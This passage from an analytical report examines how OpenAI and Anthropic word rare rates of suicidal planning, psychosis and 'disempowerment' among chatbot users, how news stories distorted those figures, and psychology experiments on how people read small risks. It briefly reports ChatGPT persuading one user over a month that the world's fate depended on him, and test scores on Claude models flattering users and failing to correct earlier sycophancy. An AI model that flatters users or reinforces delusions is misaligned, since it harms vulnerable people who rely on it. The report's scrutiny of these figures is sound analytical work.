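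The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure, and a broader definition would raise the failure rate without any change in the chatbot. Fried describes a test in which users with adult accounts repeatedly said they were 13 and ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. Common Sense Media treats this as a failure, but OpenAI says it deliberately waits for several signals, which can take up to two weeks, and applies weaker protections in the meantime. OpenAI also promised parents alerts only "in limited high-risk situations", so the testers may have expected alerts for conversations that the company did not intend to flag.

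OpenAI was reporting on its own product. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, though the institute says it has full editorial control over its results.

Parents probably most want to know how often ChatGPT replies badly when a real teenager is in crisis. Common Sense Media can't measure this from test accounts. OpenAI could ask clinicians to read a random sample of teenagers' conversations that its classifier flagged, and some that it didn't, then publish the share of crises in which ChatGPT replied badly.

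## How AI companies word their own figures

A company that publishes a rare-harm rate chooses a unit, an adjective to describe the rate, and how much else to disclose, and these choices affect what readers conclude. The table compares OpenAI's October 2025 post on ChatGPT, Anthropic's post about its disempowerment study of Claude, and the research paper behind that study.

| Question | ChatGPT post | Claude post | Claude paper |
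|---|---|---|---|
| What is the denominator? | Users active in a week; messages | Conversations | Conversations |
| Which words describe the rate? | "extremely rare" | "very rarely" | "relatively low" |
| Is there an absolute number? | No | No, only "a substantial number of people" | Yes, for an imaginary chatbot |
| Is there a starting level for changes over time? | For staged tests, but not for real traffic | Not in the text | On a chart |
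| Are the classifier's errors stated? | It mentions false alarms but gives no error rates | It mentions a check against human labels but not the result | Yes, from a small check |

### OpenAI's "extremely rare"

OpenAI says eight times, counting a section heading, that these conversations are rare, but never says how many people have them. Three of those mentions are in the sentences that give the rates. Each of these sentences begins by saying the conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare, so readers read "rare" before they see the number. The point about measurement is fair, since a few false alarms can distort a small rate, but repeating it beside every figure also encourages readers to see 0.15% as negligible.

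OpenAI's post says that distress exists in all societies and that a growing user base means "some portion" of ChatGPT conversations will include it. This blurs the difference between a share and a count. If ChatGPT doubled its users and the new ones were like the old ones, the rate of suicidal planning would still be 0.15%, but the number of people would rise from 1.2 million to 2.4 million. User growth explains a rise in the number of people, which the post doesn't give.

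Journalists, rather than OpenAI, converted the user rates into numbers of people. Casey Newton's Platformer column *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* does this for all three rates and calls the numbers "disturbingly large in absolute terms". Newton discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

OpenAI was better placed than any journalist to do this calculation, because it knows how many users were active in the week it studied and whether the rate and the total count users in the same way. Newton had only a rounded public figure. The company may have worried that a single number would look more exact than it was, but it could have given a range.

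### Reductions without a starting level

The most prominent number in OpenAI's post is the subtitle's 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fall short of the company's standards. Without the starting rate for real traffic, readers can't tell how many such replies remain.

The next table shows a 65% reduction from three invented starting rates. It is based on the rough estimate of 1.3 million ChatGPT messages a day with signs of suicidal thinking, and on the assumption that each message gets one reply.

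| Starting rate | Remaining rate | Bad replies a day before | Bad replies a day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 260,000 | 91,000 |
| 2% | 0.7% | 26,000 | 9,100 |
| 0.2% | 0.07% | 2,600 | 910 |

All three rows are consistent with OpenAI's claim, although the last column differs by a factor of 100.

OpenAI comes closest to giving a failure rate for real traffic when it says that "in some rare cases" the model may not behave as intended in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It does not make clear whether these cases are rare among all messages or among the sensitive conversations. Only 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, so a model that mishandled every one of them would still do so in just 1 of every 2,000 messages. If OpenAI meant that failures are rare among the sensitive conversations, that would be far more reassuring, and it could have shown this by reporting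 the failure rate for those conversations.

The reductions may not all have the same kind of denominator either. The 65% reduction for psychosis and mania covers "challenging" conversations in real traffic, and OpenAI does not explain which conversations count as challenging. OpenAI states the reduction for suicide and self-harm without that restriction, and attributes it to additional safeguards as well as the new model.

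Further down, the post gives a second, smaller set of reductions. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The 65% to 80% reductions come from a different comparison, between the new model and the August version of GPT-5 in real traffic. Neither set is wrong, but OpenAI put the larger one in the subtitle. Newton took the smaller one to mean that the company still has some way to go, but that doesn't follow, because the post gives no starting level for the clinicians' figures either.

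OpenAI could reply that publishing the starting rate would also have misled people. OpenAI counts any reply that does not fully comply with its guidelines, so a rate of 20% might consist mostly of small lapses, yet some headlines would have reported that OpenAI fails one in five suicidal users. That risk is a better reason to explain the standard next to the rate than to omit the rate while advertising how far it fell.

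### "Depending on the domain"

In its post, Anthropic describes severe cases as occurring "very rarely" and adds in the next sentence that even a very low rate affects "a substantial number" of people. Putting the two together makes readers less likely to miss either the rarity or the scale. Still, "a substantial number" could mean thousands or millions, and Anthropic counted conversations, so it can't tell from this study how many people were involved.

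The post gives a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, "depending on the domain". The measured rates run from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 6,000, so Anthropic rounded outwards at both ends. The word "domain" is more confusing than the rounding. Here it means beliefs, values and actions, which the post introduces as its three domains. But a later chart in the post and the paper's abstract both use the word for eleven topics of conversation, such as software development and relationships. Someone who has read the abstract first could easily think the range covers topics, and conclude that severe cases occur in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations about relationships.

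The true figure for relationships is probably higher. The chart combines moderate and severe cases, so it doesn't give a severe rate for each topic, but the combined rate for relationships is about four to nine times the average. If the rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs is raised by the same factor, it is between 1 in 330 and 1 in 150 conversations about relationships. Anthropic could have avoided the confusion by writing "depending on whether beliefs, values or actions are at risk".

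Some of the post's wording makes the findings sound worse than they are. Anthropic describes severe disempowerment as a state in which the user's independent judgement is "fundamentally compromised", but the grading scale requires much less. In one of the post's examples, a user fears a rare disease because of generic symptoms, and Claude gets the severe grade for confirming the self-diagnosis without caveats. That reply is bad and possibly dangerous, but a user who doubts it and books a doctor's appointment has not lost his independent judgement.

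The introduction to the post also states without qualification that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is increasing. The post explains only later that this trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and the heading of that section uses more cautious wording, saying that the potential for disempowerment "appears to be increasing".

Some phrases are more reassuring than the evidence supports. Anthropic writes that AI's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. But the study looked for signs of distortion, and its screening step excluded about 93% of conversations before a larger model graded the rest. A conversation without signs of distortion may still have been no help to the user.

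### A projection for no particular chatbot

Sharma and colleagues give absolute numbers for an imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. They project that 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for distorted beliefs and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. In a footnote, they call the assumed total conservative, citing ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Because the projections apply rates from Claude to a total supported by ChatGPT's usage, they are not estimates for either product.

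The paper's projection does not include a total for Claude, although Anthropic must know roughly how many conversations Claude has in a day. The sample, drawn from a single week, contained about 1,100 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs, which outsiders can use as a minimum. They can also scale up the rate of 760 per million conversations. If Claude had 10 million conversations a day, 7,600 of them would have this severe potential.

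Companies often keep usage totals private for commercial reasons. An assumed total is better than none, because it shows readers that a rate below 0.1% can involve many conversations. But the resulting figure, 76,000 cases a day, is easy to quote without the assumption. Readers who see it in a paper about Claude may think it describes Claude conversations, and those who notice the footnote may think Anthropic found that many cases on ChatGPT.

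### Scores and relative scores in one post

In December 2025, Anthropic published a post on user well-being that reports some results as absolute rates and others only as comparisons. On sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, its newest models scored 70% to 85% lower than an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.1. According to its caption, the chart shows relative performance rather than absolute rates, so readers can't tell how often any of the models encouraged a delusion, only that the newer ones did better. Anthropic adds that it had already considered Opus 4.1's rates of sycophancy "very low", but it doesn't give those rates.

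For suicide and self-harm, the same post gives the scores themselves. The last column below is calculated from them.

| Staged test | Appropriate replies, Opus 4.1 | Appropriate replies, Opus 4.5 | Relative fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 50% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 86% | 68% |
| Taking over a troubled conversation from an older model | 36% | 91% | 86% |

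The new Claude model fell short in 14% of the longer conversations and 1.4% of the single messages, but someone who saw only the last column would think it handled the longer conversations better. OpenAI's 65% could describe a situation like either of these.

Anthropic also published a poor result for its then-current models. It gave them older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic and tested whether they would change course. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately 10% of the time, and the best of the three models did so 37% of the time. Anthropic attributed this to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. OpenAI's least flattering score, 27% on its psychosis and mania test, was for a model it had already replaced, and that score made the new model look better.

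None of these tests measures how often such conversations happen. Claude.ai has a classifier that displays a banner with helpline details when a conversation seems to involve suicide or self-harm. Anthropic could count how often the banner appears, but the post does not include that count. It would be an imperfect measure of risk because the banner also appears for fiction about suicide.

### What the critics asked for

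Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, quotes Steven Adler in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, warns that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Raicu follows the quotation with the 65% to 80% reduction that OpenAI reports in its subtitle.

Adler welcomed the rates in a New York Times opinion article published the day after OpenAI's post, and asked for regular reports that people could compare over time. Newton also hoped for new data within six months or a year.

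Regular reports would limit a company's choice of when to publish. OpenAI released its rates together with news of an improved model, whereas a company that reports every quarter also has to report after a bad one. Keeping figures comparable over time is harder, and OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not match past ones. A company that changes its definitions can calculate one period's figures under both the old and the new version. If the old definition gives 0.15% and the new one 0.20% for the same week, readers know the difference is due to the method.

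Adler's earlier work is also relevant to the missing starting level. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of chats in which ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, over nearly a month, that the fate of the world was in his hands. He reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. One man's chats can't establish a rate, but the result suggests that OpenAI had the means to count such replies in ordinary traffic.

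### The disincentive to disclose

There is a good case for defending the companies. OpenAI published its rates voluntarily, and it disclosed in the same post that the estimates may change materially, the categories overlap, the classifiers raise false alarms, and the test scores don't represent average use. The post led to headlines about more than a million suicidal users. A competitor that had never searched its logs got no such headlines, although its users may have been just as distressed.

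A company that publishes its research can get a mixed reception even from a sympathetic writer. In his column, Newton praised OpenAI for publishing the research, and in the next paragraph he wrote that millions of people were using its products in worrying and even dangerous ways.

Companies also have legal reasons for caution. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) describes a subpoena that several US states sent to OpenAI in an investigation of user safety, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. A lawyer could use a published rate as evidence that a company knew some of its users were in danger. But a subpoena can also reach unpublished figures, so the legally safest course may be not to measure the problem at all, which would be worse for the public than a badly worded post.

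However, the disincentive doesn't justify every omission. OpenAI gained little by leaving out the user total, since readers could calculate it. It may even have hurt itself by leaving out the starting level of bad replies. A low level would have been good news, so some readers will assume it was high.

### Figures published since

OpenAI has used an easier-to-read format for good news. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, it reports that "nearly 9 in 10" teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a single week. These categories are very broad, since "information" could cover almost any question. In a similar format, the estimate for suicidal planning among all users would be 3 in 2,000.

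OpenAI's October 2026 report on teenagers found that users with access to the teen version of ChatGPT sent more messages about education, according to a Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The item doesn't give the size of the increase or the baseline. If OpenAI compared the weeks before and after the August launch, the start of the school year could explain the rise.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI published a count without a rate, the opposite of what it had done a year earlier. It had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September because of possible violence. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no number of users. It also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests. With roughly a billion weekly users, 200 referrals would be about one for every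 5 million users over three months.

The number of referrals depends on OpenAI's decisions as well as its users' behaviour. Software flags conversations, trained staff review them, and the company refers those that seem to show an imminent and credible risk to other people. More referrals next quarter could mean more threats, a lower threshold or more reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. If the same people decide on referrals, a low count could partly reflect a backlog.

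OpenAI wrote that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports on two cases. Rijo describes one of them, the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Readers can learn from two cases that a referral sometimes leads to police action, but not what happened after the other 198 or more.

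In the same post, OpenAI promises a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, describes two new measures that would be easy to count. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. But according to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing the number of ended chats or listed any other metrics for the report. It has promised "meaningful findings" about how it handles harmful content. The six-month cycle gives Adler the regular schedule he asked for, but OpenAI could still change the metrics from one report to the next, or leave out suicidal planning and psychosis.

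## How news reports changed the figures

Most people who know these rates probably learned them from a news story. Some journalists reported the rates accurately, but others changed their meaning, often by shortening a phrase or relying on another outlet's summary. The examples here come from coverage of OpenAI's October 2025 post and Anthropic's January 2026 study. They were selected to illustrate types of error, so they don't indicate how often journalists make them.

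### Slipped decimals, missing weeks and extra millions

The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that "about 0.7% of active weekly users—around 600,000 individuals" showed signs of psychosis or mania. The count is roughly right, but OpenAI's rate was 0.07%. At 0.7%, the count would have been 5.6 million. Readers could find the error from the story itself because it also gave the count and the total of 800 million users. With only the percentage, they would have had to look up OpenAI's post.

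The same story opens with the claim that more than one million users "have expressed suicidal thoughts", without mentioning that the figure is weekly. That sounds like a total for ChatGPT's whole history, which would be much less alarming than a million every week.

heise online's *ChatGPT* inflated the count, reporting that "millions of people" speak to ChatGPT about suicidal plans each week. OpenAI's rate implies about 1.2 million. Even Platformer, whose column is among the most careful, has a subheading about "millions" who show signs of emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Each group has about 1.2 million people, and OpenAI warned that its groups overlap. The combined total passes two million only if no more than a third of each group also belongs to the other, which OpenAI's post doesn't reveal.

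A journalist can also make an estimate look more exact than it is. Dataconomy (2025) wrote that "precisely 0.15 percent" of users have such conversations. OpenAI had written "around" and warned that the figure might change materially.

### Two groups merged into one

OpenAI gives a rate of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania and a separate rate of 0.15% for suicidal planning. PSL Hub's *ChatGPT shares data on how many users exhibit psychosis or suicidal thoughts*, which reproduces the opening of a BBC report, instead applies the 0.07% rate to signs of emergencies "including mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts".

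The merged figure can't be right, because it covers everyone with signs of suicidal planning, and they alone make up 0.15% of users. The share of users with either kind of sign is between 0.15% and 0.22%, or about 1.2 to 1.8 million people, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The merged figure works out to 560,000 people, less than half the minimum.

Other outlets printed the same mistake. The full headline of Arise News' *OpenAI Reveals 0.07% of ChatGPT Users Show Signs Of Psychosis* ends with "Or Suicidal Thoughts". Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) gives 0.07% as the combined rate, then a higher rate of 0.15%, apparently for suicidal conversations alone. These stories are worded so similarly that they probably repeat a single error rather than three separate ones. Newser's *In a Week, 1.2M ChatGPT Users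 Show Suicidal Intent* (2025) also credits the BBC but reports the two rates separately.

An accurate sentence would be "About 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent."

### The wrong unit and the wrong chatbot

The television station KTNV reported that "such conversations are rare, about 0.15% of users". The sentence starts with conversations and ends with a share of users. OpenAI gave no rate for conversations, so "about 0.15% of users" is correct only if the sentence is about users throughout. (ABC7's 9%, a test score reported as a usage rate, is a more serious change of denominator.)

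Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reported the figures for users and messages separately but said that 0.05% of messages have "those same indicators" as the 0.15% of users. The message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a story about the Claude study, appears to apply Claude's rates to ChatGPT. After mentioning ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it continues, "At the measured rates, that would mean approximately 76,000 conversations per day" with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues projected the 76,000 for an imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. The Decoder left that assumption out, so the figure seems to follow from the 800 million users. Applying the 0.076% rate to 800 million would give 608,000, and would also confuse users with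 conversations.

The 76,000 would also be a poor estimate for ChatGPT because it assumes 100 million conversations a day, which is fewer than one a week for each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. If Claude's rates applied to ChatGPT, the daily number would probably be much higher, but nobody knows whether they do. Reporters could accurately give about 76,000 as the daily number for a hypothetical chatbot with Claude's rates and 100 million conversations a day.

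### Signs turned into acts

OpenAI estimated how many users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Moore, writing for the British radio station LBC, changed this to "A staggering 1.2million people a week discuss taking their own lives with ChatGPT". Zeff (2025) made a similar change in a milder headline, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

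"Talk about suicide" is broader than OpenAI's category. A student writing an essay on suicide prevention talks to ChatGPT about suicide, and so does a father grieving for a son who died by suicide, but neither should be counted in the 0.15%. So the number of people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide is probably well above 1.2 million. Moore's "taking their own lives" overstates the finding. It presents a classifier's finding of *potential* planning as a fact about each person, although some of the 1.2 million may be false alarms. "About 1.2 million users a week show signs of possible suicidal planning" would be more accurate and hardly longer than either version.

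Windows Central also reported possible signs of a mental health problem as requests for help. It correctly multiplied 0.07% by 800 million, but described the resulting 560,000 users as "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help". Someone in a manic episode may show possible signs of mania while asking ChatGPT to help him launch several businesses, without wanting any help with his mental health.

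### Potential turned into effect

In *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*, a story for the technology site Futurism, Tangermann wrote that one in 1,300 Claude conversations "led to reality distortion" and one in 6,000 "led to action distortion". Those are the rates of severe *potential* for distortion, which Claude's replies can have even if the user ignores them.

The study found signs that users had taken on a distorted belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. Tangermann's figure for beliefs is well above the measured rate of effects, while his figure for actions is close to the measured rate only by coincidence.

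The headline goes further by referring to psychosis, which the study did not measure. Tangermann explains that the research covers "disempowerment potential" and not "confirmed harm", but only near the end of the story, so readers who stop at the numbers will miss it.

BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* made a smaller change, reporting "signs of reality distortion" in 1 in 1,300 chats. Readers can infer from "signs" that the evidence is indirect, but the researchers found signs of distortion in only 1 in 2,100 conversations. Ars Technica's *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* calls the study one of "potential", but it also refers to "manipulative patterns". Anthropic wrote that users are *not* being passively manipulated, since they usually ask for these replies and accept them with little resistance. Anthropic has an obvious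 interest in that description, and a reporter may reasonably dispute it, but readers should know that "manipulative" is the reporter's word.

### Signs turned into causes

The Arise News story describes hundreds of thousands of people "potentially experiencing distress through interactions with the AI model". The word "through" suggests that ChatGPT causes the distress, which OpenAI's post doesn't claim. Replacing "experiencing distress through" with "showing signs of distress in" would avoid implying this.

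An accurate sentence can still suggest a cause because of what surrounds it. A 2026 article on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund tells the story of a man whose experience fits a growing number of cases linked to chatbots, and he compares chatbots to cigarettes before people knew they caused cancer. The next paragraph begins "The scale of the problem is only now becoming clear" and gives the figure of 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most readers will take these to be 560,000 people like him. The article quotes OpenAI's later warning that the estimates are uncertain, but that warning is about the size of the number and doesn't correct the impression that chatbots caused the symptoms.

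The article also says OpenAI "disclosed" the 560,000, although journalists calculated that number from OpenAI's rate. Zeff's headline ("OpenAI says") and Moore's opening ("OpenAI has revealed") make the same attribution. Ars Technica's headline was more accurate: *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. If the count turned out to be wrong, attributing it to OpenAI would lead readers to blame the company for a calculation it didn't publish.

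### Headlines with only one number

Zeff, Newser and Ars Technica put only the count in their headlines, while Dataconomy and Arise News put only a percentage. All five stories give the other kind of figure in the text, so the difference mainly affects people who read only the headlines. Someone who sees "1.2M ChatGPT users" on one site and "0.15%" on another might not realise that both headlines describe the same estimate.

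A headline with only the count also makes large products look more dangerous than small ones. Suppose a companion chatbot has a million users and 1% of them show signs of suicidal planning each week. The headline figure would be 10,000 people, which sounds small beside ChatGPT's 1.2 million, although the rate is almost seven times as high. A headline with only the percentage omits the number of people affected, which could be a few hundred for a small product with ChatGPT's rate of 0.15%.

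News reports often repeat OpenAI's description of the percentage along with the figure itself. PSL Hub, Arise News and Health Tech World all quote "extremely rare", and each adds that the number of people is large. When the BBC asked about this, OpenAI conceded that the small percentage amounts to a meaningful number of people. SigmaLive's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT mental health data amid scrutiny* includes that reply, which is missing from OpenAI's own post.

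### Reports that kept the meaning

Newton's report in Platformer shows that a reporter can fit nearly everything readers need into a few short paragraphs. He gives each rate, the total number of users and the resulting count, and attributes the rates to OpenAI. For outside context, he adds that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Readers can't compare that yearly figure directly with a weekly rate, but it does show that suicidal thoughts are common among young adults in general, not just in chatbot conversations. Newton also leaves open how far chatbots might trigger or worsen these conditions.

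In its October 2025 story on the OpenAI post, The Decoder paired the rates with counts, wrote that the people "could" show such symptoms, and repeated OpenAI's warnings that the estimates are rough and the groups overlap. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*, which the Australian Psychological Society republished, gives only a count in its headline but pairs each rate with a count in the text. It also quotes OpenAI's definitions word for word, so readers can check the summary against them.

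### Where the changes began

To Vima introduced the misplaced decimal point. News reports also introduced the merged category, though OpenAI's wording made this easier. Shortening "mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania" to "mental health emergencies" produces a phrase that seems to include suicidal thoughts.

For the Claude study, part of the change began at Anthropic. The paper gives a rate for "severe reality distortion potential". In its post, Anthropic names reality distortion as the most common form of severe potential and says it "occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations". The meaning is clear in context, but anyone who copies only the second half of the sentence loses the word "potential". Tangermann, who quotes the post, used the stronger phrase "led to". But Anthropic also explains in the post that it cannot confirm harm, and The Decoder, working from the same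 material, put "potential" back beside each rate.

### Studies of press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) studied the same sequence of paper, press release and news story in health research. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, they collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. If a paper reported that wine drinkers get more cancer and a newspaper reported that wine *causes* cancer, they wanted to know which claim the press release had made.

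The researchers looked for three changes: more direct advice to readers, stronger causal claims from studies that had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

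| Type of exaggeration | News exaggerated when the release was, 2011 | When the release was not, 2011 | When the release was, 2014–15 | When the release was not, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal research applied to humans | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

In 2011, between 33% and 40% of releases were exaggerated, depending on the type. The second study again found a strong link between releases and news for causal claims and animal research, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition of exaggerated advice is the reason. If a paper links chocolate to better health and a press officer adds a sensible reminder not to eat too much, their coding counts the reminder as exaggeration. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related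 Science News*, found broadly similar patterns in releases from scientific journals.

The evidence is mixed on whether exaggerated press releases got more news coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. But a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues describe found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

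These studies can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because some papers may be easy for press officers and journalists alike to exaggerate. To test this, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices. They assigned 312 draft releases to four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For the second, they suggested a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, and for the third, they suggested both. For the control group, they suggested only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

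The randomised comparison showed a small effect. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the researchers had suggested matching wording and 52% when they hadn't. The differences for the main claims in the stories (62% against 60%) and for statements about cause (15% against 10%) could be due to chance.

The trial was a weak test because the groups barely differed. The main claim matched the evidence in 91% of the final releases with suggestions and 82% of those without. Press offices could reject the suggestions, and many drafts were already cautious.

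Adams and colleagues therefore compared releases by what they actually contained. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did and 32% when it didn't. Statements about cause appeared in 20% of news stories when the release included one and in under 1% when it didn't. These gaps are much larger, but this comparison isn't randomised, so careful press offices may differ from careless ones in other ways. Neither analysis found that caution reduced coverage.

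### How far this applies to AI companies

Journalists almost never add a caveat that a release lacks, but 20% of stories repeat one that it contains. A warning in a footnote, such as OpenAI's about overlapping groups, is probably repeated less often. The wording of the main claim carried over more often than separate caveats did, so Anthropic would probably get the qualification into more stories by writing "potential" next to "1 in 1,300" than by explaining the term elsewhere in its post.

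But the studies covered universities and journals, mostly in Britain, and almost all of them came from one group of researchers. They measured exaggerated claims about cause, exaggerated advice, and animal results applied to humans, but not changes to denominators or units. A university also usually wants its finding to sound important, while a company reporting harm among its own users has reason to make the harm sound small. Journalists may also trust an AI company less than a university and rewrite its claims more freely.

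The research method would be easier to apply to AI usage studies than the results. Researchers could collect every news story about a company's post, have two people compare each one with the original, and count the swapped units, merged groups and missing weeks. They would learn how often each error occurs and how many were already in the post.

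## Experiments on how people read small risks

A reader who knows that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users should react the same way to "0.15% of users", "15 of every 10,000 users" and "1.2 million users", because all three express the same estimate. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people react the same way to different formats. In a typical experiment, all participants read about the same risk in a randomly assigned format, then say how large or worrying it seems.

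Most of this research is about illness, the side effects of medicines, or gambling. The broadest summary of the medical research is *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 466 findings from 161 articles published up to 2020. It grades the evidence on each format from "strong" to "insufficient", based on the studies' quality and how far they agreed.

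### A total, a percentage or neither

One of the closest tests to the AI figures used a rate of 0.18%. In *Correcting COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions via Information Provision*, Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,008 adults in Japan in April 2023 and asked how likely they were to catch COVID-19 in the next month. Before answering, one group read that Japan had recorded 226,007 cases in the past month, and another read that the infection rate for that month was 0.18%. A third group read a warning, without case numbers, that the next wave might be larger than the last, and a fourth read nothing.

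| What people read first | Median estimate of their risk | Chose 5% or more | Chose less than 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.42% | 46.8% | 17.4% |
| The total | 4.31% | 46.4% | 16.5% |
| The percentage | 1.25% | 32.6% | 21.6% |
| The warning | 6.44% | 54.9% | 14.1% |

The total made almost no difference. People would have had to divide it by Japan's population of about 125 million to get a risk, and the results suggest that few did. Readers of a headline that gives only "over a million people" would have to do the same kind of calculation.

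Reading the percentage lowered the median answer sharply, but it was still about seven times the figure people had just read. Some of the gap may be reasonable, since the question was about the coming month and official counts miss people who never take a test. It is harder to explain why nearly a third of this group still chose 5% or more. At the other extreme, over a fifth chose less than 0.01%, a slightly larger share than among people who had read nothing. So a small percentage corrects many people's exaggerated fears, but may also lead a few to think the risk is practically zero.

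By 2023, people in Japan had lived with COVID-19 for three years and had firm impressions of it. Few people have any idea how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, so the first number they see, even a total on its own, could affect them more than either number affected the Japanese participants.

### Counts that seem larger than percentages

People who judge a risk by the number of cases, a tendency called denominator neglect, should find a large count more alarming than a small percentage. *How to make a risk seem riskier* describes a well-known demonstration by Yamagishi (1997), in which the same people rated the riskiness of various causes of death using rates per 100 people and per 10,000 people. They rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 of 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high.

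In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) point out a weakness in Yamagishi's design. Participants learned the denominator only at the start of each session, and the two sessions were a week apart. While rating cancer, they saw only "1,286" or "24.14" and had to remember the denominator. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who see "15 of every 10,000" written out, but better evidence about people who see "1.2 million" in a headline and the 800 million further down, if at all.

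Some people favour the larger count even when they can see both totals. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) let people choose between two containers, one offering a 1-in-10 chance of success and the other a 9-in-100 chance. According to *Innumeracy and incentives*, 61% chose the second, which had more winning items but worse odds. When the second container's odds were 7 in 100, 40% still chose it. Someone who reasons this way would think ChatGPT more dangerous than a small companion chatbot with a far higher rate of harm, because ChatGPT has more cases.

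Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) found that clinicians judged a psychiatric patient more dangerous when they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would be violent than when they read of a 20% chance of violence. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* discusses a possible reason, which is that counts of people provoke stronger emotions than an abstract percentage. A group of 20 violent patients is easier to picture than a percentage.

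Later results conflict. In three of the four scenarios in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people thought side effects were more likely when they read counts instead of percentages. Ancker and colleagues found six comparisons of percentages with counts out of 100 or 1,000, and none of the five that varied only the format showed a difference in how likely the event seemed. Those comparisons did not measure worry, so counts could still worry people more without making the event seem more likely.

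The side-effects study also shows how hard it is to test people's understanding of very small risks. Two of its scenarios used risks of 0.1% and 0.01%, but participants could answer only in whole percentages, so someone who understood 0.1% correctly still had to choose between 0% and 1%.

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) covered risks from 0.01% to 20% in online experiments in the UK. It reports that a risk seems higher when given as a count out of 10,000 than as a percentage, though the differences were generally small. For the AI figures, this suggests that "15 of every 10,000" will seem somewhat larger than "0.15%", but not enough to frighten a calm reader.

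### Why "1 in 667" seems larger than "15 in 10,000"

Pighin and colleagues ran the first experiments on what they named the *1-in-X effect*. They showed Italian volunteers a risk stated in one of two equivalent forms and asked how high the probability seemed.

| Risk | Participants | Formats | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria on a trip to Kenya | 63 | 1 in 200, or 5 in 1,000 | 3.8 and 3.1, out of 7 |
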